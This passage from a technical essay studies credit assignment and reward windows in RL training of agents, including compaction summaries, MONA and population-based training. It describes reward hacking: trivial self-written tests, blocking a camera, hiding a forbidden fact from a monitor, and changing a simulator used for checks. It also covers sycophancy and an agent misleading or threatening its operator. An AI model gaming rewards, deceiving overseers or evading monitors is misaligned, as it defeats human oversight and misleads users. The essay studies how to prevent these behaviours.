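The model trained only on the final answer made no successful searches and ended up worse than before training. This is weak evidence about credit assignment, because the other two versions also had extra information about what counts as a good search. Comparing the merged and separate rewards is more useful, since both use the same information. In the merged version, the reward for the earlier search adds noise to the update for the answer. But Wei and colleagues also scale the two rewards separately, which changes their relative weight, so better credit assignment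 may not explain the whole 17-point difference.

Their method also needs many more trajectories as the number of turns grows, because it samples a new group of alternatives at each turn. With five turns and groups of eight, it needs 8⁴ = 4,096 trajectories for one question. A critic avoids this sampling by estimating how well the rest of the task will go. *VETTA* (2026) trains one critic to make these estimates for both whole turns and individual tokens. A critic may also use information that the agent doesn't have. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, credits SWEET-RL with introducing this kind of critic for multi-turn agents. With such a critic, a turn can get credit for later effects that the agent had no way to predict.

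Designers can also base a turn's reward on chosen later outcomes. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), an agent takes notes in some sessions and answers questions in others. Each note-taking session's reward is the average score on the questions, plus up to half a point for valid tool calls. If the agent gets three out of four questions right, every note-taking session receives 0.75 from the questions, including any session whose notes weren't needed for any question.

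The table applies these methods to the first reply in the orchid example:

| What the first reply is scored on | Later effects it can profit from | Advantage of asking over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The final rating | Any effect on the final rating | +0.4 |
| Its own rating | None, unless the rater predicts them | −0.3 |
| Its own rating and later ones | Any effect on a later rating | +0.1 |
| Its own rating and a critic's estimate | Effects that the critic can predict | −0.3 to +0.1 |
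| A chosen later outcome, such as a healthy plant | Effects on that outcome | Depends on the outcome |

The critic row uses λ = 0 and no discounting. The advantage is −0.3 if the critic gives the same estimate after a question as after a guess, and +0.1 if its estimates are accurate.

### When a task outgrows the context window

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A coding agent may fill this window long before it finishes a task. The software running the agent then has the history summarised, and the agent continues from the summary and perhaps its last few steps. Engineers call this *compaction*.

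Whether the agent succeeds can depend on the summary. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept the same coding agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 per cent.

Several training methods therefore treat the summary as one of the agent's actions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, a code editor company, says that training applies the final reward to every token the model writes, including its summaries. If a summary leaves out a file path that the agent needs later and the task fails, training makes that summary less likely. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way. SUPO, a method from Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) described in *Beyond the Context Window*, also trains tool use and summaries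 together, giving every part of an attempt the same credit.

*Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) reports that trained summaries halved the errors caused by compaction. The trained summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, while summaries from a carefully written prompt averaged more than 5,000. The figures are Cursor's, from its own benchmark.

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of credit for reading long documents. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and rewrites a note of about 1,000 tokens after each piece. At the end, it answers a question using only the note. Every rewrite receives the final answer's advantage, so recording a fact from the first page increases the reward only if the fact survives all the later rewrites. Training documents had about 60,000 tokens and took roughly 12 rewrites. On documents of 3.5 million tokens, or about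 700 rewrites, the 14-billion-parameter model still answered 71 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 80 per cent on short ones. The model therefore kept useful facts through far more rewrites than it had been trained on.

ReSum splits the trajectory at each summary, which is written by a separate model that training doesn't update. Wu and colleagues call each piece an individual training episode, but they give every piece the advantage from the final answer. A search before the summary can therefore earn credit for helping the agent answer after it. In Carlsmith's terms, each piece is an intuitive episode, while the incentivized episode covers the whole task.

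### Credit across the summary

Splitting the data this way can still distort credit when the trainer uses GAE. If the software places the final reward at the end of every piece, an early summary appears to come just before the result. Li and colleagues correct this by multiplying the advantages in each piece by (γλ)ᴺ, where N is the number of tokens the model writes in later pieces. If γλ is 0.9999 and the model writes 20,000 more tokens, the early piece keeps about 14 per cent of its uncorrected credit. They call this an approximation because it doesn't pass the critic's later estimates back across the summary.

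To test whether crediting the summaries helps, they also trained a version whose summaries were masked from the loss. The table gives success rates for the model GLM-4.5-Air on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Every version used compaction during the test.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
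| Without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, summaries masked | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With compaction, summaries credited | 66.4% | 26.2% |

The 1.9-point gain from crediting summaries on SWE-bench Verified is small compared with the variation between test runs. The evidence from Terminal-Bench is stronger, especially for a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, whose score rose from 12.4 to 20.2 per cent. The larger model's summaries grew longer and more detailed during training when they received credit, and shorter when they didn't. The uncredited summaries may have changed because the same parameters also produce the agent's other actions.

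Li and colleagues' CompactionRL uses a critic, and it beat SUPO, which assigns credit uniformly, by 4.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. But the critic may not account for the whole gain. When they averaged the loss by piece instead of by token, CompactionRL's score fell to 60.0 per cent, about where the model started. Under that averaging, each token in a 1,000-token summary counts fifty times as much as each token in a 50,000-token stretch of work. They say that GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, is trained with CompactionRL.

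Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) say in *RECAP* that the final reward is too noisy to judge a single summary by, because many later actions and summaries also affect the result. They add a reward for how well each summary preserves the agent's behaviour. After each summary, the trainer compares the probabilities the agent gives to its next tokens with those it would have given if it could still read the full history. The closer they are, the higher the summary's reward. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised scores by 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 4.6 on a set of research questions, compared with training on task success alone.

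This extra reward covers only the agent's behaviour up to the next summary. It can also reward preserving a mistake, because if the full history would lead the agent to repeat a failed command, a summary that leads it to do the same scores well. The final reward has to correct this. Because the measured differences add up over tokens, a summary can also score better by leading to a shorter stretch of work. Jiang and colleagues report that their agents made fewer tool calls, which could reflect this incentive as well as better summaries.

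Other methods train only part of the system or replace the summary. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains a separate summariser on how a fixed problem-solving model continues from the summaries. In *ECHO* (2026), the agent instead keeps its latest three turns and chooses up to eight earlier ones to carry forward. According to *Self-Credit* (2026), ECHO directs credit to the chosen turns when an attempt succeeds. A turn that helped by changing the environment would miss this extra credit if the agent didn't choose it.

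The main methods treat summaries as follows:

| Method | Who writes the summary | What the summary gets credit for |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | The agent | The final reward |
| SUPO | The agent | The final reward |
| MemAgent | The agent | The final answer |
| CompactionRL | The agent | The final reward, reduced for distance |
| RECAP | The agent | The final reward and preserving behaviour until the next summary |
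| ReSum | A separate model | Nothing, because training doesn't update its writer |

### What pays only in a long window

Investigation usually takes time now and helps later. Reading a file doesn't make any tests pass, so a one-step reward for passing tests gives the agent no incentive to read before it edits. With a reward that also counts later steps, reading gets credit if it leads to a better edit.

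It can also get credit for saving work. Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort, x, which combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set the shape of the penalty curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 points for an effort of 3 and 6 points for an effort of 15. A search at the start that reduces the total effort from 15 to 3 lowers the penalty by 4 points. The penalty rises more slowly as a task gets longer, so each extra step adds less to it in a hard task than in an easy one.

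A long window can similarly encourage preparation, such as writing a test before changing the code or recording an error message that the agent will need after the next summary. It can also discourage preparation that the agent never acts on. Cursor penalises agents that create to-do items and leave them unfinished. A one-step window couldn't do this, because when the agent writes an item, nobody knows yet whether the item will be finished.

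But a long window also rewards the model for making a later check easier to pass. In the orchid example, suppose the model first warns that sick orchids nearly always die. Users rate this reply 0.3, but they then expect so little that they rate a guess at the treatment in the second reply 0.9. The total of 1.2 beats the 1.1 for asking about the roots, although the guess is right only half the time. If each reply were scored only on its own rating, the warning would lose to an immediate guess. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to remove the incentive for this kind of multi-step strategy.

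Coding agents often have access to the programs that check their work. Cassano and Rush describe a test in which an early version of Composer worked for 170 turns to make the game Doom run on a processor simulator that the user had supplied. In a summary printed in the post, the agent recorded that it had changed the simulator's memory system because it kept running out of memory, and that one of the changes could hide bugs. This may have been a sensible repair, and Cassano and Rush don't report whether the final check used the changed simulator. If a check during training used the changed simulator, and the change helped the game pass, then every step that led to the change could get credit for the pass, as could the summary that told the agent about it.

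## Short windows with far-sighted approval

If designers don't want a coding agent to earn credit for changing the program that checks its work, they can end the window before the check. But a one-step window also removes the credit for useful preparation, such as reading a file before editing it. MONA, short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, keeps the short window and is meant to restore that credit. An overseer estimates how useful each action will be later, and the agent receives the estimate immediately as part of its reward. In a blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they want agents whose long-term plans humans can predict, even if humans wouldn't notice that a plan was bad.

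### Approval in place of later rewards

In state s, MONA trains the agent to choose the action a with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Later rewards and later approvals don't count towards this action.

In MONA, the overseer's approval replaces a critic's value estimate. A critic learns from later rewards, so it can assign a high value to a trick that nobody understands. The overseer has to estimate an action's value without seeing what the action led to.

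Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues divide it into two kinds, where a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to:

- In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action gets a high reward. An example is a chatbot reply that flatters the user.
- In *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy gets a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are necessary but not enough on their own.

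The gloomy warning about orchids is a multi-step hack, because it pays only when a treatment follows that users now rate too generously. Suppose an overseer approves each first reply according to how likely the plant is to get the right treatment afterwards:

| First reply | Its own rating | Rating of second reply | Approval | Score with both ratings | Score with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
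| Ask about the roots | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Warn that the plant will die | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The warning ranks first when both ratings are in the window, but last with MONA, where asking ranks first. The warning comes last with MONA as long as the overseer sees no way for it to help the plant, even if they don't realise that it is a trick.

### Tests that are easy to pass

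Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. Given a programming problem, the model wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. A frozen copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

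Both training methods used these rewards. Ordinary training gave the tests credit for the code's later score, while MONA credited them only with their own score, which served as the approval.

Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to high measured reward but poor results on held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, all ten tests used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the code returned its input unchanged. Code that sorted the list would also have passed, but it is eight characters longer, which adds 0.016 to the length penalty. The MONA models had lower measured reward but did better on the held-out tests.

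Suppose that trivial and varied tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and that the model's code passes all of the trivial tests but only 70 per cent of the varied ones. The correctness score has a weight of 0.1 and is added to the pass rate, so ordinary training favours trivial tests, with a total reward of 1.09 against 0.79. With MONA, writing either kind of test earns 0.09, because the later pass rate does not count towards the reward for that step.

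A tie gives the model no incentive to write varied tests either. If the MONA models kept writing them, the habit probably came from earlier training, so part of the good result depends on how the model behaved before MONA training. The MONA models did try multi-step hacks during training, though, so they didn't avoid these hacks just because they had never found any.

In a similar two-step experiment on loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to base decisions on a forbidden fact without alerting a monitor, but training with MONA did not. In a further experiment, two agents competed in a series of auctions and could have gained by taking turns winning at low prices. Agents trained on the whole series tried this but ended up competing, as the MONA agents did. The result was inconclusive because there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

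### An agent that blocks the camera

The experiments with language models had only two steps. To study longer windows, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step.

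If the honest plan takes 5 steps and the camera plan takes 15, the honest plan earns 0.95 and the camera plan earns 1.85. An agent that optimises over five steps can find the honest plan, but the camera plan's second reward falls outside those five steps.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's policy directly instead of training a network, which let them set the horizon to any number of steps. To simulate the overseer, they worked out how much future reward to expect from each position if the agent did the task properly, then added random noise. They found that:

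- With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did what the designers wanted.
- With longer horizons, it blocked the camera more often.
- With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even when the noise was large, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.
- With no approval at all, it also needed a longer horizon, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

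In later versions of the grid, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A designer of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose a horizon cautiously.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether a short window works only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack. They started PPO training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. The short window therefore changed what training rewarded, as well as what the agent tried.

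### Approval that responds to outcomes

Designers might want to replace the overseer's guess with a measurement. In the coding task, they could give the agent's tests to a second model, have it write the code, and use its success as the approval signal. They could keep the second model frozen so the trained agent couldn't develop private conventions with it.

But trivial tests are easier for any programmer to pass, including a frozen one, so this approval would reward the agent for writing them. The update still contains a single score, but that score now depends on events after the action, so the incentivized episode extends to the second model's result. When Farquhar and colleagues computed approval this way in the loan experiment, the trained model learned to influence the frozen model's decisions, and the hacking returned. Freezing the second model removes the agent's incentive to coordinate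 with its own later steps, but leaves its incentive to influence whoever acts next.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to set approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer sets approval | What can earn credit |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Actions that help with the overseer's own plan |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Actions whose benefits the overseer can see |
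| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Also tricks that the forecaster foresees and the overseer doesn't |
| Finishes the task themselves and measures the result | Also nudging the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | Anything that ordinary training rewards |

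The main experiments with language models used approval of the second kind. The third kind can fail even though the score includes no observed outcome. If traders bet on how users will rate the second reply about the orchid, they will correctly predict a rating of 0.9 after the warning. If that prediction is used as the approval, the warning scores 1.2 and again gets the highest score. So a forecast protects against hacking only if it is about the outcome the designers want, such as a healthy plant, rather than the rating used as a proxy for it.

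### A reproduction with learned approval

A human can't approve every action in a long training run, so a practical system would need a trained model to do much of the approving. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested simple versions of such a model. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour, another whether it belonged to hacking, and the approval was the difference between their predictions.

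| | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from results that the original researchers had released, so they are not new evidence, though he did rerun the version that computes the policy directly. The learned-approval runs were new, but they lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations were run only once. Even in the best run, the agent usually failed at the task. Hacking requires pushing two boxes into the hole, which an agent can't do if it can't push in one. As Heath acknowledges, the absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

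The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from. A program can supply them in this grid because the hack is known, but MONA is meant for situations in which nobody can recognise the hack. Heath tested only the grid, so he did not check the results with language models.

### An agent in a sealed room

MONA lets the agent's actions affect the world but withholds credit for most of the effects. An earlier design instead physically blocks the effects until the rewards are final. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps receive a reward of 0.

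The agent chooses actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed. Gaining power outside the room would therefore earn it no reward. Designers can still get useful work from the agent, for instance by having the operator reward it for a research proposal that looks promising. That reward has the same role as approval in MONA.

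This argument concerns the real situation, but the agent acts on a model of the world that it learns from experience. Two models may fit that experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator types, and in the other it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change later. An agent with the second model might try to trick the operator into starting a chain of events outside the room that ends with a higher number in memory.

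Cohen and colleagues want the agent to prefer the first model. They point out that predicting what happens in the room takes limited memory, and that tracking the outside world during an episode takes more. So they scale the agent's initial belief in each model by βˡ, where l is the number of memory cells the model needs and β is a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

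They prove that, for a small enough β, the agent will probably settle in the end on a model in which outside events can't raise its current reward. They also prove that it will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses actions for it. The results depend on several assumptions:

- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
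- The true environment is among the models the agent considers, and the mentor's true way of acting is among the policies it considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that links the agent's reward to its effects outside the room needs more memory than the true one.

Cohen and colleagues' only evidence for the last assumption is that successful agents on a public set of games used more memory in larger environments. The third assumption makes the design impossible to run, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The safety result also holds only in the long run. In the meantime, they expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward, and to learn this before it knows enough to plan anything outside, but they don't prove it.

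The window here is a whole episode, so the agent can spend many steps misleading the operator. It has an incentive to give answers that seem correct to the operator, whether or not they are. It could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. MONA would give earlier steps no credit for making the operator easier to mislead later, but it has no door to keep an action's effects inside the room.

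### Lost performance

In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who approved moves one at a time would have scored it badly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such moves difficult, if not impossible, to learn, but argue that rewarding strange moves is safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward may be wrong, the overseer can't tell whether a baffling strategy with a high score is brilliant or a hack.

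The MONA paper also proves that a MONA agent can do better than the expert it learns from. If the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it, the agent earns at least as much as the expert from every state. If the approval equals what the best possible policy would go on to earn, MONA finds the best policy. Both results assume perfect optimisation and accurate approval, and they concern the measured reward, which may not be what the designers wanted.

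In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use, and suggested that developers first improve their monitoring. But developers may struggle to tell when they need MONA, because it is most useful when nobody can see the hacking. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using it where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some.

### Who works out the consequences?

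Much of the debate predates MONA. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), which questions whether a short window is worth having. One objection is that a short window moves the hardest part of the work from the agent to the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the designers can give no reward at first and a high reward when a good reply arrives, and credit assignment links that reward back to the email. With a one-step window, the overseer has to judge the email before any reply arrives.

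Defenders answer that someone has to predict the effects of important decisions anyway, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score one, and they would rather trust the overseer's prediction than the agent's. That is a good answer for distant effects, but not for the email, where the reply may come the next day and the designers would lose useful information by ignoring it.

The overseer could read the whole exchange before approving each email. But if the first nine emails mislead the overseer into thinking that the tenth achieved something wonderful, the overseer will approve all ten, and training will reinforce the deception much as it would with a long window.

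A more technical objection is that approval and reward are interchangeable. If M(s, a) is the approval for an action and s′ is the state that follows, designers can define a reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. An agent trained on R with a long window then has the same best actions as an agent trained on M with a one-step window. Suppose the overseer gives an honest first action 5 and a deceptive one 3. Deception would lead to a mistaken approval of 9 on the next and last step, and honesty to an approval of 4. With γ = 1, the converted rewards for the first step are 5 − 4 = 1 for honesty and 3 − 9 = −6 for deception. Over both steps, honesty earns 1 + 4 = 5 and deception earns −6 + 9 = 3.

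The equivalence holds because R subtracts whatever the agent stands to gain from the next approval, so the agent has the same incentives over the long window as it would over the short one. If designers simply added up the approvals instead, the agent would get a total of 12 with deception and 9 without it.

Ngo's opponents mainly point to the mistakes people make when designing rewards. In one boat-racing game, an agent went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person who had to approve each manoeuvre would not have approved of the circles. The reply is that approval safe enough to prevent this kind of behaviour may also be too weak to train a capable agent. An overseer who approves whatever they expect will help the agent collect more berries will also approve of it gaining power, if they expect that to help.

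How much this matters depends on the overseer. An overseer who also judges the agent's methods can refuse to approve of a power grab, but only if they recognise it. Some defenders concede that a short window offers little advantage when the agent is more capable than its overseer, and hope to give the overseer enough help from AI systems to remain the more capable one. Defenders and critics agree that training with a short window needn't produce a model that thinks only one step ahead.

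### Persuading the overseer

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain each action before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this can make the agent more likely to use single-step hacks, such as misleading the overseer about that action.

Liang and colleagues remedied the problem in their shopping assistant by showing the rater how the purchase turned out. MONA rules this out because the score would then depend on an outcome. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep to forecasts and deal with false claims in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking them. They expect a single bad action to be easier to spot than a plan spread over many steps, and describe this as a pragmatic argument.

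Their position is more convincing when the agent can influence the outcome that the rater sees. It is less convincing in the television example, where the rater only had to learn whether the screen was 8K. Designers could also score the agent on how closely its action matches what the overseer would have done. The agent then gets no reward for persuasion, but it can't learn to do better than the overseer.

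### How large a step should be

If the model in the coding experiment wrote its tests and code in one response, with one combined score, MONA would treat them as a single action. The model would then be rewarded for writing tests that are easy to pass, and the short window would make no difference. Even with separate steps, the model can cheat in the second step by writing code that recognises each test and returns a stored answer.

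Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to use the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, but to keep it well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. For today's chatbots, a step might be one reply. They expect the limit to be lower for much more capable systems, but nobody knows by how much.

Designers can also lengthen the horizon while keeping the steps small, by counting the next few rewards before adding the approval. This usually raises both performance and the risk of hacking, but not always. Suppose there is no approval, and one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 while another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and earns 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the second and earns −91.

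An agent can also set up a hack by accident. In Camera Dropbox, it might push a box in front of the camera on its way to something else, and the remaining steps of the hack may then fit inside the window. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for the whole plan.

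## When credit crosses the boundary

A one-step window limits what each gradient update can reward, but training often includes other procedures, such as comparing whole models and copying the best ones. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests of whether these procedures can restore an incentive that the updates hide.

### Two tests of short-sighted training

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. This lowers the total expected error over the two steps if that variance is above 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the current error, so it pushes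 both predictions towards 0.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't see. It works like the daily choice between taking and giving, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Even so, policy-gradient agents with a discount factor of zero learned to defect, as the earlier calculation predicted. The ordinary learners in the prediction test also behaved as intended.

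### Adding an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. After each interval of a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, including their parameters. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In both tests, it ranked the learners by their result on the last step of the interval.

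The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but many learners now predicted more than 0.5 or cooperated. This happened most with large populations and short intervals. A population of 1,000 is more likely than one of 10 to include a learner that does unusually well by cooperating, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

Cooperation may arise partly because the outer loop selects over a longer time span than the updates do. If the interval is ten steps, a learner's score on the tenth step depends partly on its ninth action. This can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step.

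The other explanation is that a learner's current policy is correlated with its previous action. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one, A, starts defecting. The table continues their example, without gradient updates, until the population settles. After each step, the outer loop copies the best agent's policy to the worst agent, which stays in its own environment.

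| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Other three | Change after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | B becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | None, since B's policy is copied onto A |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | None, since A already cooperates |
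| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | B becomes a cooperator |

Defection spreads once and then dies out, even though every comparison uses the reward from a single step. Each agent's reward soon depends on its own last action, so defectors end up with less reward than cooperators.

Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. To test the longer time span, they used policy gradients as the outer loop and gave that loop the sum of the rewards over the interval. The agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, which fits the earlier calculation in which inherited rewards cancel out of policy-gradient updates. To test the correlation, they used an algorithm without an outer loop.

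### Cooperation from Q-learning

Q-learning with a discount factor of zero tracks the average reward for each action and usually chooses the action with the higher average. The agents in this experiment chose at random on 10 per cent of steps. In three of the first five runs, the agent kept cooperating on about 80 to 90 per cent of steps.

When an agent usually cooperates, most of its cooperative steps follow another cooperative step, so they earn 0 instead of −1. In the cooperating runs, the averages for both actions stayed near −0.07. Given the reward table, this means that about 93 per cent of cooperative steps followed another cooperative step, compared with only 43 per cent of defections. If the average for defecting rises above the average for cooperating, the agent starts to defect repeatedly. It then earns −0.5 per step until the average for defecting falls and it switches back.

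Some runs were still cooperating after 50,000 steps. But only 10 of 30 runs learned to cooperate most of the time, and for that Krueger and colleagues had to give the agents an artificial memory of a defection that earned −0.5 and set the first step as if the agent had just cooperated. Without this start, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment therefore proves that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how often a zero discount factor fails to produce it in practice.

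### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. They run one copy of the environment per learner and move every learner to the next copy after each step. If there are more copies than steps in the interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop acts.

In the example with five agents, A would still earn 0.5 for its first defection, but the next agent in that environment would receive the lower reward that followed. A's policy would therefore keep scoring well and spread. Swapping brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

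Swapping didn't work in the simulated recommender. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever topic they see, and they visit more often if they like what the recommender shows them. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with and without an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps.

The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. Accurate recommendations change interests even without an outer loop, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. The outer loop caused more change only above 60 per cent accuracy, perhaps because weaker recommenders couldn't exploit their influence on users.

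With the outer loop in place, swapping had no clear effect on how much the users changed. Each recommender changes its own users, so the copies of the environment become less alike, and a recommender that suits one group of users may not suit the next.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tried swapping when they tested path-specific objectives on this simulation. Swapping slowed learning at first, so users' interests drifted less. But practice with different audiences later made the recommenders more accurate, and interests then drifted more than they did without swapping. They point out that each learner eventually returns to the same environment, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. They didn't repeat the two small tests.

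### Selection by developers

Developers run outer loops when they tune settings, choose between checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), or test models on users. Any of these can reward effects that the gradient updates ignore.

Suppose designers train the prisoner's dilemma agent with policy gradients and use a search program to choose the discount factor by ranking runs on total reward. Agents trained with a discount factor above 0.5 learn to cooperate and average about 0, while the others average about −0.5. The search therefore picks a value above 0.5, which gives the agent a longer window than the designers wanted.

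A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users, can measure effects over days or weeks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the chatbot model GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Before release, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users seemed to like it.

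How people use a model can depend on what it said in earlier conversations. If developers choose the model that more people return to the next day, they select for whatever made people return, even if each reward in training covered only one response.

The flattery may have had a different cause, however. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and says that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The gradient updates alone could therefore have produced the flattery, and the A/B test failed to stop it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its user forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Selecting models on long-term use would address this, but it could also reward a model for making users dependent on it.

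### How strong is selection?

Selection can only choose among the differences that already exist between models. Suppose that a tendency to flatter follows a bell curve across the candidate models, with a standard deviation of s, and that its correlation with the developers' metric is r. If the metric follows a bell curve too, picking the candidate with the best result raises the tendency on average by:

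| Candidates | Average increase in the tendency |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 × r × s |
| 8 | 1.42 × r × s |
| 1,000 | 3.24 × r × s |

Choosing among a thousand candidates has little more than twice the effect of choosing among eight. The choice has little effect if the candidates hardly differ or the metric hardly depends on flattery.

Replacing the worst fifth of a population with copies of the best fifth moves the average by about 0.56 × r × s each time. Population-based training can do this hundreds of times, as long as new differences between models keep appearing. Gradient updates don't need these differences, which is another reason to accept Carlsmith's view that occasional choices by researchers matter little.

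The comparison also depends on whether the gradients oppose the behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection for cooperation had to overcome updates that favoured defection. If a behaviour doesn't affect the scored reward, the gradients neither reinforce nor discourage it, and weak selection can gradually make it more common.

### Training on a model's own filtered outputs

Selection can also act on outputs instead of models. Developers often sample many responses from a model, keep the good ones and fine-tune the model on them with ordinary next-token loss. The training code defines no reward, discount factor or episode, but the filter serves as a reward.

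Let F(y) be 1 if response y passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't, and let J be the share of responses that pass. The average gradient of the log-probability over the responses that pass is

E[F(y) ∇log π(y)] / J

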